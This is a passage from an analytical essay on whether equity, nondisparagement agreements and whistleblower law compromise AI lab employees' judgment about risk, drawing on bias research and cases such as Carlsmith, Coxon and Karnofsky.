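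An altruistic employee might argue that it is better to sign and donate the money. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak was worth more than the good he could have done with his equity. Another thought it clearly was, because signing such an agreement with a major lab should probably rule a person out of leading AI safety work, especially in policy. A third said that ordinary confidentiality agreements were perfectly reasonable, but that anyone who had signed a secret nondisparagement agreement should probably not hold a role in which people might take silence about a company as approval. The third view seems right, because silence in such a role is misleading. A signer who advised a government on which labs to trust would deceive the people who relied on her even if she never lied, while one who went to work on medical software would deceive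 hardly anyone.

OpenAI's May 2024 memo removed most of these excuses for the people it released, though they had some reason to stay nervous until the company changed its tender offer rules a month later. After that change, a former employee who could say something important about risk without revealing secrets could no longer blame the exit papers for her silence. She might have other reasons for it, such as hoping to work in the industry again.

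### Whistleblower law since 2024

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier labs from preventing or punishing certain reports of catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. The whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may have no protection under it. The section covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not statements to the press.

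Congress may yet override the state's rules. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also prohibit retaliation against AI whistleblowers. If it became law and displaced SB 53's whistleblower protections, employees would have to rely on the federal ones.

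A separate Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), deals only with whistleblowers. Grassley and five other senators, three Democrats and two Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. It was still in committee in July 2026, with no hearings or amendments listed, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026) think the bill already does most of what a good law should, but warn that it could still leave out contractors who test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law.

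Even a good law can be hard to use. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that the company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. They argue that hardly anyone could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that current employees will notice this. An exit agreement that threatens equity, by contrast, leaves written evidence.

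SB 53 would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI publicly after he left. He had no particular incident to report when he resigned, and he risked his equity to keep that freedom. A lab can comply with SB 53's whistleblower rules and still ask departing employees not to criticise it publicly, as long as they remain free to make the reports that the law protects. OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped routinely asking for this, but they did so by changing their own policies, which they could change again.

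## Does holding equity distort employees' judgment about risk?

Former employees who stayed silent about OpenAI to protect their equity presumably knew why they were doing it. Equity might also influence people without their noticing, by making a dangerous model look safer than it is. There appears to be no published research on whether this happens at AI labs. But researchers have studied lawyers, auditors and drug companies in comparable positions, and some lab employees have described how they think equity affects them.

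### Knowing choice and honest error

Suppose a risk evaluator's tests suggest a 10 percent chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. She might think this far too dangerous for the public but recommend release anyway because a pause would cost her $3 million. She would then be knowingly putting her own gain first, like the shareholder whose self-interest favours release at any risk below 15 percent. Or she might look hard for flaws in the alarming tests, accept the reassuring ones without checking them, and so put the risk at 1 percent and recommend release in good faith. This is motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusion they want by weighing evidence unevenly, often without noticing.

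Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* attributes much of the trouble with conflicts of interest to unintentional bias rather than corruption. Fear of punishment, or of dying in the catastrophe, might deter an evaluator who believes the risk is 10 percent, but it will do much less to deter her if bias has led her to believe it is 1 percent. Her colleagues will also find the bias harder to catch, since she isn't lying and would give the same answer in private.

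Experimenters can pay people for accurate private answers to test whether they believe what they say or are only pretending. The payment gives people a reason to stop pretending, but it won't change the answers of those who believe what they say.

### Taking a side

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their co-authors ran a series of experiments of this kind, using a lawsuit. One volunteer plays a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and another plays the driver. Both read the same 27 pages about the case. Before they negotiate, each guesses what a real judge awarded and earns a small reward for coming close, so exaggerating only makes the reward less likely. Yet *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in the early experiments plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Pairs whose guesses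 were far apart were also more likely to run up legal fees instead of settling.

In a later version of the experiment, some volunteers learned which side they were on before they read the file, while others learned only after they had read it and made their guesses. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor 2006) explains that the researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. People who knew their side from the start failed to settle more often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. If so, a lab employee who made up her mind about AI risk before she joined has some protection, but she will hold equity when she reads later test results, and that could bias how she interprets them.

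The effect may be smaller than it first looked. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, and people who knew their side from the start again settled less often. But the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis, which weighs rival hypotheses against the data, mostly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider their replication a success.

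A bigger experiment found a large bias in people with no money at stake. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, had 391 law students argue an insider-trading case in class, randomly assigned as the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or the judge. Most had spent 40 minutes or less on the case when he asked who would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, and the judges fell in between. In two of the semesters, he reminded a random half of the students to answer as neutral observers rather than advocates, but this made no detectable difference.

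Babcock and colleagues found that it helped to have people list the weaknesses in their own side before negotiating. They ran the motorcycle case with 98 business students and asked half of the pairs to make such lists. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $21,783 among pairs who made no list and $4,676 among those who did. The share of pairs who failed to settle was 35 percent without the lists and 4 percent with them. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have picked up on what the experimenters wanted. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped; they expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

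All of these volunteers had an opponent, but lab employees judging a model do not. The experiments show that even well-meaning people can easily come to believe what suits their side. They don't measure how much of this bias a financial stake would produce by itself.

### Money or loyalty?

Auditors are a closer match for risk evaluators. They check a company's accounts for outsiders who rely on their work, but the company pays their fees. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the official standards did not clearly settle. Half were asked to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

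That is a modest gap, but the auditors had good reason to be careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The client was also imaginary. If the same gap appeared among risk evaluators, they would approve eight more of every 100 borderline models than an independent evaluator would.

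In a second experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a fictional company, half as buyers and sellers and half as their agents. Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped their client would reward them with future business. Each agent also gave the experimenters a private valuation of the company and earned an extra $3 if it came close to the experts' figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The kind of pay made no significant difference to these valuations, and even agents on a flat fee favoured their client.

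This seems to count against blaming equity. If people take their client's side even when they gain nothing by it, a lab employee on a fixed salary may be as biased as a colleague with shares. But the experiment was too small to settle the matter. It split 56 agents among six groups, so each group had only about nine. The incentives also came to only a few dollars, while many lab employees hold shares worth millions.

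Moore and colleagues suggest why money might change beliefs less than loyalty does. An agent who argued for a high price because she would earn more knows why she did it and doesn't need to believe it. One who did it out of loyalty lacks that explanation, so she may persuade herself that the price was right. This account applies better to a salesman on commission than to a shareholder. Lab employees don't receive shares for saying that a particular model is safe, so an employee who says so is unlikely to think she did it for the money.

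### Employees who keep quiet

The best evidence about real shares and ordinary staff probably comes from research on accounting fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined stock options at 663 firms that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). During the alleged misreporting, these firms granted 14 percent more options than companies that had not been accused, and their grants fell by 32 percent once it stopped. Misreporting firms that no insider exposed had granted 78 percent more options than those that whistleblowers exposed.

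Call and colleagues think the companies were giving employees a reason to keep quiet. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial" and asks for more research to rule out other explanations. One could be that fast-growing companies short of cash pay their staff in options and are also tempted to exaggerate their profits, without using the options to keep anyone quiet.

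Holding stock can also give employees a reason to speak up. If fraud will eventually ruin the company, an employee who has to hold its stock for years should want to stop it early. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* makes this argument but also cites contrary research, including a 2018 paper by Rose, Brink and Norman on stock that employees are free to sell. Similarly, a lab employee whose shares are locked up would lose money if a hidden flaw in a model caused a scandal before she could sell. She would have a reason to prevent the scandal, but not necessarily to tell outsiders about the flaw.

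Even if options do keep employees quiet, the study can't show how. An accountant might know that the figures are false and keep quiet for the money, or she might persuade herself that they are aggressive but legal. Records of option grants and whistleblowing would look the same in either case. The findings therefore bear more directly on whether shareholding employees report danger than on whether they can see it.

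### Companies that test their own products

Labs test many of their own models for danger, much as drug companies run trials of their own drugs. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared trials sponsored by manufacturers with other trials. The sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to show that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 other trials showed that a treatment worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

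The sponsored trials seemed to be run at least as carefully as the others, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the real treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A lab could likewise run competent safety tests and then overstate the good news in its report's summary.

The evidence is weakest on harms, which matter most for the comparison with AI. Only four papers covered harms, and their combined result is compatible with sponsored trials being anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable findings on them. Manufacturers may also pay for trials of the drugs they expect to succeed, which would produce more favourable results even if nobody's judgment were biased.

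That second problem also affects newer figures. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

These studies concern a company's money rather than personal holdings like a lab employee's shares, so a better comparison might be experts who write treatment guidelines for doctors and have financial ties to drug makers. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which favourable recommendations were 1.26 times as common when there were conflicts of interest. The confidence interval was 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be large or zero.

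### Declaring an interest

Employees who write publicly about AI often mention that they hold equity in a lab. This is honest and lets readers discount what they say, but readers may not know how much to discount, and disclosing the equity may make the writer more biased. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article, which Martin summarises, that even after auditors disclose a conflict of interest, investors can't accurately allow for it, and that disclosure could make the auditors more biased. Cain, who worked with Loewenstein and Moore, wrote his doctoral dissertation on the shortcomings of disclosure.

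An adviser who has disclosed her financial interest might feel free to push her own view harder, or might exaggerate because she expects people to discount what she says. For example, an evaluator might begin an internal meeting by reminding everyone that they all own shares, and then feel that she has dealt with the problem. The argument is weaker for a lab's published safety reports, because readers already assume that the company wants to sell its product.

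### From auditors to AI labs

There are three reasons to expect a stronger bias at AI labs than in these studies. First, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore thought it took very little ambiguity to produce biased judgments, and there is a lot of ambiguity in questions such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it is far more capable. Second, the sums are much larger. Third, employees get little feedback, and someone who underestimates the chance of extinction may never find out. Babcock and colleagues thought that litigants could learn about their bias only by repeatedly going to trial and losing, and that even then most would blame the judges.

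There are also reasons to expect a weaker bias among lab employees. They have far more at stake than $3 in getting the answer right, including their own lives. They argue about risk with colleagues for years, while Spamann's students had less than an hour. Some of them also joined because they were frightened of AI, so they started with a bias in the other direction.

A simple survey of employees' opinions wouldn't show whether equity distorts their judgment, because people choose where to work. Spamann makes this point about practising lawyers, who may have taken their cases because they were already confident in the clients. If staff with large holdings were less worried about AI, it might be because worried people refuse such jobs or sell their shares early. According to Samuel Marks of Anthropic, concern there rises with seniority, although senior staff usually hold more equity. One wouldn't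 expect this if equity were the main influence on their opinions, but senior staff may also know more about the dangers.

A better test would compare people whose holdings differ by accident. Two engineers might join a lab a month apart, before and after a funding round that triples the price of its shares. They do the same work and see the same evidence, but one has about three times as much to lose. A researcher could ask many such pairs to assess the same test results, reward answers that match an independent panel's, and see whether the richer engineers were more reassured. The researcher could also compare their assessments of their own lab's models with those of a rival's, because equity should mostly bias their judgment of their own lab's.

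Until somebody does this, we can conclude only that working for a lab probably makes people judge it more kindly, and that equity probably adds to the effect by an unknown amount.

### What employees say about themselves

In an online discussion, one Anthropic employee who holds equity said that when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly, he did not notice his shares affecting his decisions "basically at all." He thought that his friends and colleagues, his secure and prestigious job, and his fear of saying something wrong all put pressure on his judgment, and that equity accounted for a "tiny tiny fraction" of that pressure. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never consciously thinking about the money was poor evidence that it had little effect on him. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take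 his word for it.

The experiments support the person who replied to him. In Moore and colleagues' study, buyers' agents thought that their role had lowered their private valuations by about $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a further experiment, 57 percent of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25 percent were. Moore and colleagues also cite the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who in 2004 refused to withdraw from a case involving his friend Dick Cheney, then vice president, after they went duck hunting together. Scalia, who scorned the idea that a justice could be "bought so cheap," may have been right about himself, but he was not in a good position to know.

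However, the same study gives some support to the employee's ranking. The agents' private valuations depended heavily on whose side they were on, but how they were paid had no detectable effect. The employee said roughly the same about himself, though he can't have worked it out by introspection alone.

A philosopher who was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, took the conflict more seriously. He thought equity might bias his views and, separately, that what was best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. He still planned to accept the equity, at least for the time being. His reasons included the good he could do by donating it, his own security and freedom, and the chance to help his family. He intended to live so that he could leave the company, or see the shares lose their value, without hardship.

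Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, describes his own motivated reasoning in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). For a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He now thinks he believed what he needed to in order to "keep doing the work I loved." After ChatGPT came out, he could no longer keep this up, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks of AI.

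Bengio has given up the view he describes, so he has less reason to defend it than the Anthropic employee has to defend his current one. But his account also rests on introspection. People who change their minds tend to find bad motives for their old views, and in the same essay he urges lab staff to leave and help efforts like his own non-profit. Many unbiased researchers also thought that dangerous AI was a long way off. The most useful part of his account is that he blames his attachment to his life's work, which would have been just as strong if he had never owned any shares.

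### Salary, friends and the mission

Employees have many reasons besides equity to think well of their lab. An engineer with no equity would still lose a large salary if the lab closed. Most of her friends may work there, and she may have told her family for years that she is helping to make AI safe. If she concluded that the lab was making the world more dangerous, she would have to admit that she had wasted those years or done harm.

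Equity can distort an employee's judgment enough to matter even when other biases are larger, though some employees conclude that it is hardly worth worrying about. Suppose friends and status already lead an evaluator to put a 10 percent risk at 6 percent, and her shares lower her estimate to 5 percent. That further drop may take her estimate below the level at which she would object. Her biases are also likely to reinforce each other, since colleagues who own the same stock will tend to find the same arguments persuasive.

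Equity also differs from friendship and mission because it almost always favours whatever makes the company more valuable. It makes an employee want to avoid a scandal, but seldom gives her a reason to want a long pause. Friendship and mission can push her towards caution. A safety researcher whose closest colleagues are frightened will feel pressure to be frightened too, and one who believes in the lab's stated purpose may feel bound to speak up when the lab cuts corners. People outside the labs have biases too. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI would find it awkward to conclude that the danger was small.

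Salary, like equity, depends on the lab surviving, and an employee with a big mortgage may fear losing her salary more than a fall in her shares. But an extra month of safety tests would leave her salary unchanged, while it could cost a shareholder a great deal if it let a rival launch first. So equity probably matters more than salary in decisions about speed, and salary matters more when an employee considers whether the lab should exist.

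### Shareholders who warn about extinction

Many lab employees talk about the danger, which would be surprising if equity stopped them from seeing it. Evan Hubinger and Marks presumably hold Anthropic shares, as nearly all their colleagues do, and both gave their warnings while the company was preparing to go public. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, which isn't low by the standards of the field. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

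Their warnings show that equity doesn't stop everyone from seeing risks or speaking about them, but it could still have affected what they said. Nobody knows whether Hubinger would have said 10 percent or 30 percent if he owned no equity. The comparison with the survey is also rough, since most of its respondents had careers in the same field and answered before ChatGPT came out.

It also matters how much money a warning could cost the person who gives it. A statement that AI in general could kill everyone applies to every lab and needn't hurt any one lab's share price. Some people even hear it as advertising, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Calling for the whole industry to slow down would also cost a shareholder fairly little, since rivals would slow down too. She would stand to lose more by saying that her own lab should delay its next model while competitors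 go ahead, or that it makes the world more dangerous by existing.

An employee could therefore be right about the size of the general danger and still be biased in her employer's favor when she judges whether the company's presence reduces it. The second judgment justifies her staying, and it is much harder to check. An employee with millions of dollars in one lab should be especially suspicious of her belief that its competitors are worse.

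Inside a lab, though, an equity holder who argues for caution may be unusually persuasive, because she can tell her colleagues that she supports a delay even though it will cost her money too. If she held no shares, they might think caution was easy for her.

### Blame for a bias one cannot see

An evaluator who thinks a release is too dangerous but recommends it to protect her shares is clearly to blame. It is harder to blame one who sincerely misjudges the risk. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for how conflicts of interest compromise professionals, often without their realising it. If an evaluator couldn't have noticed or corrected for this bias, her mistake looks like bad luck.

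A drunk driver can't help reacting slowly, but we blame him because he chose to drink before he drove. An evaluator who accepts $10 million in shares, knowing that she will have to judge the company's models, has also chosen something that may impair her judgment. On this view, she can be responsible for accepting the shares even if she isn't to blame for how she reads a particular test.

The comparison is too harsh in two respects. The driver knows that alcohol will slow him down, while the effect of shares on the employee's judgment is uncertain and may be small. He also has very little reason to drink before driving, whereas she might have good uses for the money or be unable to get the job on other terms. She is more like a driver who takes a useful medicine that carries a warning about drowsiness. Taking it may be reasonable, but he then has to be more careful than other drivers, and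 he can't claim after a crash that the drowsiness was a complete surprise.

How carefully an employee must guard against bias from her equity depends on her job. If a cook in the lab's canteen underestimates AI risk, it hardly matters, because nobody relies on the cook's view. An evaluator's colleagues do rely on hers, and so do members of the public who have never heard of her. If evaluators had to be people whose judgment equity couldn't sway, as some would insist, nearly everyone would probably be disqualified. The auditors who favoured their imaginary clients weren't unusually weak people, and a lab that sought evaluators who were sure of their own immunity would probably end up with the least self-critical ones.

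An evaluator who holds shares can do something about her bias. Spamann's experiment suggests that she can't remove it by resolving to be fair, but the business students who wrote down the weaknesses in their own case were much less biased. Before she decides, she could write out the strongest case that a model is dangerous, or ask someone without shares to do it. If she knows about the problem and takes no such step, she is to blame for that, even if her final judgment is sincere. People commonly believe that others are biased and they themselves are not. This is a natural mistake, so it excuses her a little, but much less once somebody has told her that most people make it.

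A lab has less excuse than an evaluator who is misled by her own feelings, because it decides how to pay its evaluators and can compare the judgments of many of them over time. Moore and colleagues complain that professional codes mostly respond to conflicts of interest by telling people not to be influenced by them. A lab that pays its evaluators in shares and only tells them not to be influenced deserves some of the blame for their honest mistakes.

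## Would cash pay, selling or refusing equity remove the conflict?

A lab that doesn't want its risk evaluators to profit from a release could pay them in cash, as Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed in 2024. He argued that people had spent years debating elaborate safety schemes, such as sealing an AI in a box where it could only answer questions, while labs neglected a much simpler problem, that nearly everyone responsible for warning of danger stood to lose a great deal of money by doing so. He thought the money could sway even honourable people, because they rationalise when the facts are unclear, and he expected that it would rarely be obvious how dangerous a particular model was.

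Cash pay would end an evaluator's financial interest in the share price, but her salary, her friends at the lab and her belief in its mission may bias her as much as equity does. Since Anthropic's listing, an evaluator there could also use her cash pay to buy the company's shares, so the lab would have to forbid her to own them.

### Warnings that cost money

One objection to Scholl's proposal is that colleagues may take an evaluator's call for a pause less seriously if the pause would cost her no money. Shares may well make her warnings more believable, but they may also stop her from giving some. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. An evaluator with shares warns about 6 of the dangerous models and 5 of the safe ones. An evaluator without shares warns about 9 of the dangerous models and 14 of the safe ones. The shareholder's warnings are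 right 6 times out of 11 and the other evaluator's only 9 times out of 23, so it makes sense to take the shareholder's warnings more seriously. But she misses four dangerous models, while the other evaluator misses one. Replacing her would catch three more dangerous models but add nine false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than three times as bad as delaying a safe one, as it surely is when the models might kill people.

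The objection is more serious if managers ignore any warning that costs the evaluator nothing. One participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal replied that a lab where this happens has a broken system for managing risk. The participant said a lab should decide in advance what it will do at each level of estimated risk, and then do it, however loyal or self-sacrificing the evaluator seems. The objector agreed, but didn't expect labs to work like that any time soon, and still concluded that they should pay risk evaluators in cash.

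Evaluators also need their colleagues' trust. If they are paid like everyone else, engineers may see them as part of the team and accept an unwelcome decision from them more readily than from people they see as rivals. But the same closeness could make evaluators too lenient, and their colleagues would then trust reports that are too reassuring. In the experiment with agents negotiating the sale of a company, even those on a flat fee favoured their own client.

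### What cash would cost, and who would get it

Replacing equity with cash would also be expensive if it covered many employees. One participant estimated that a mid-level engineer at a big lab earns $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 such people would cost roughly $600 million a year. But few of them evaluate risk, and by the same estimate, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), so a year of cash for those evaluators would cost less than 0.03 percent of the proceeds.

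It is harder to decide who counts as an evaluator. Some people design the tests, others run them, and others write the report. An engineer who has never worked on safety may be the first to notice that a model is behaving strangely. A list of evaluators would also make it harder to move in and out of the role, since an engineer who joined the testing team for six months would first have to get rid of her shares. The participant who raised this problem thought labs should still define the role, because they need to know who decides whether to release a model. Another would have liked all technical and policy staff to go without equity, so that many people could assess the risks without this bias, but feared it would cost too much.

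Paying only the testing team in cash would leave in place the larger conflict, which belongs to the executives who make the final decision on a release. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. An evaluator on a cash salary could write an impartial report and then hand it to an executive with that much company stock. Her impartiality would still be useful, because an executive finds it harder to approve a release against a frank report than after a reassuring one.

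### Equity that pays only if AI turns out well

Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely made life much better. Ordinary shares already become worthless if everyone dies, so this condition adds little in the case of extinction. It would help more with smaller disasters, which a company's share price might survive.

Windfall equity would do the most good if its value depended on how AI turned out for the world, whichever lab built it. Suppose an employee would lose $3 million on ordinary shares if her lab paused and fell behind. With this kind of equity, she would lose nothing by pausing, as long as somebody eventually built AI safely. But someone would have to decide when AI had made the world much better. Employees might wait decades for that decision, so a recruit with a mortgage would probably value the equity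 at close to nothing.

Someone else proposed paying evaluators nothing until there was good proof that their warnings were correct, and then giving them a huge prize. Another participant answered that this would exclude competent people with no other income, and that being short of money would make evaluators easier to influence. The prize would also give them a reason to hope for danger, and nobody could collect it for correctly predicting extinction.

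### Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence with what we know today. When Scholl asked why he was comfortable taking equity, Carlsmith agreed that refusing it would remove much of the conflict, but said the sum was too large to turn down casually.

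Besides his own freedom and his family's needs, he was thinking of what he could donate. He guessed that people who share his aims should on balance be glad that some Anthropic employees accepted equity, depending on how much they gave and to whom. These are good reasons to accept a conflict of interest, but they don't reduce it.

Carlsmith left open the possibility of selling or giving up his equity later, for instance if his influence at the company grew. That is sensible, since the conflict matters more in a more powerful job. But he would make that decision as a shareholder, perhaps when the shares were worth far more than when he joined. He pointed out that he would have a conflict even before any equity vested, because he would get equity by staying.

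He also distinguished between several policies. A lab could give equity to nobody, which would remove the conflict for executives as well as evaluators, but at the rate OpenAI grants stock, that would be extremely expensive. It would be far cheaper to pay only safety staff in cash and match everyone else's total pay, which is close to what Scholl proposed. The two packages would be equal when offered but might not stay equal for long. At Anthropic, a safety researcher who had taken cash in early 2025 would have seen the engineers around her grow rich, and she might then have asked to move to a team that paid in shares.

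If a lab adopted neither policy, safety staff could go without equity and get nothing in its place. Carlsmith worries that lower pay would put off strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money, and he thinks there are many of them. Informal pressure to refuse equity would amount to much the same pay cut, except that the most conscientious employees would be the most likely to give in. The lab would save money on the employees who worried most, while those who ignored the pressure would keep their shares.

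Carlsmith was unsure which of these norms would be best, and this affected his own choice, because part of the value of refusing equity is encouraging others to refuse it too. Of the options he described, cash at equal total pay seems best for evaluators, though only a lab can introduce it. It removes their stake without making the job less attractive on the day they accept it.

### Selling, refusing and leaving early

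An employee whose lab offers no such arrangement can still sell her shares, but this may leave much of the conflict in place. If she has $4 million in vested shares and another $6 million still to vest, selling all her vested shares leaves her with 60 percent of her stake. She may not be able to sell that many. On Anthropic's first day of trading, staff could sell 10 percent of theirs, as Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. The shareholder in the earlier example, who has $10 million in stock, would out of self-interest favour a release at any risk of extinction below 15 percent. Selling a tenth of her shares lowers that threshold only to 13.5 percent.

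Selling is also hard for outsiders to interpret. An employee who sells may be trying to protect her judgment, but she may also want a house or expect the price to fall. If she warns the public about her lab a month later, people can say she secured her own money first. At a listed company, an evaluator who sells because she has just seen alarming test results that the public doesn't know about could be guilty of insider trading. It is safer for her to arrange, before she knows anything alarming, to sell each block of shares as soon as she is allowed to. That would also spare her from deciding again every few months with money at stake.

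Refusing equity from the start removes more of the conflict, because the employee has nothing waiting to vest. It also gives her unusual credibility. The Anthropic employee who thought his shares hardly affected his judgment had seriously considered not taking them at all, or irrevocably committing all of them to charity, so that in a crisis the company would have at least one person visibly free of this bias. He kept the equity because he thought the good he could do with it outweighed that benefit.

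That could be a mistake if hardly anyone else refuses. Outsiders can compare the first insider without shares to all the others, but a hundredth would add very little. Which employee refuses also matters. A participant in the discussion cared more about Carlsmith's equity than about this employee's, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to hold a position that required public trust.

Someone who resigns before her shares vest ends her conflict completely, but she also gives up her say in what the lab does. Her sacrifice makes it hard to accuse her of speaking for money. But it can also bias her, because after giving up a fortune over a danger, she will find it painful to conclude that the danger was small.

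### Coxon's two sets of shares

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, had worked there for four months. He told Axios that employees have to stay six months before any equity vests (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*), so he left two months too early to keep any. How much he gave up isn't public. If he had held a $4 million grant vesting evenly over four years, staying two more months would have been worth $500,000.

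Coxon mentioned his equity because many people dismiss talk of extinction as advertising. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This answers that suspicion well and shows that he was probably sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right about the danger. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned from other labs over safety after years of work. Those researchers may have been just as sincere, but their stock had presumably already vested, so they gave up less money by leaving.

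However, Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his former employer. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so a warning that damaged only Anthropic could make him richer, while one that led governments to slow down the whole industry would probably make him poorer. Readers therefore have reason to be a little sceptical when he criticises Anthropic in particular, and to take him more seriously when he says that all the labs are racing.

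His statements don't look like an attempt to help OpenAI or raise the price of his shares in it. He accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp what was at stake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon has no stake in Anthropic's share price, while Hubinger probably still has a large one. Their agreement is better evidence than either statement alone, because the same financial motive would not explain both. However, they worked at the same company and could share biases from working there.

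### Who gains when an employee gives up shares?

When an employee leaves, the company may grant her unvested shares to her replacement, who then gets the money. If it never issues them, every other shareholder's stake becomes slightly larger.

If an employee forfeits $1 million of Anthropic stock and the company doesn't reissue it, the value passes to the remaining shareholders. Zinner gives Amazon's stake after the listing as 14.6 percent and Google's as 13.4 percent, so Amazon would gain about $146,000 and Google about $134,000. The seven co-founders would gain roughly $90,000 between them, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 5 percent of the company, would gain about $50,000. An employee who resigned to protest against the AI race would therefore pass more than a quarter of the money to two companies that help finance it, one of which also builds frontier models.

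Forfeiting the shares still serves its purpose if she wanted to stop profiting from the lab or to speak without a financial interest, whoever gets the money. But it doesn't in itself help the people at risk, whom she can help only through what she says or does next. She could have stayed until the shares vested and donated the money, but that would have meant more months of work she thought was wrong.

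If an employee refuses equity when she is hired and gets nothing in exchange, the lab keeps the shares and pays her less. She would do better to ask for cash of equal value, even if the lab offers only part of it. An employee who sells her shares, by contrast, keeps their value as cash.

### Shares with votes attached

Shares can also give their owner some control over the lab. Holden Karnofsky, who helped build the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. When he moved to a think tank in 2024 to work on reducing AI risk, Scholl guessed that he was one of the ten or so people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky (2024) replied in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity. He said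 the decision was hers, and that selling or donating all the shares could affect how Anthropic was governed because they carried important voting rights. He also doubted that selling would reduce his conflict of interest much, since nobody would think him impartial about a company his wife ran.

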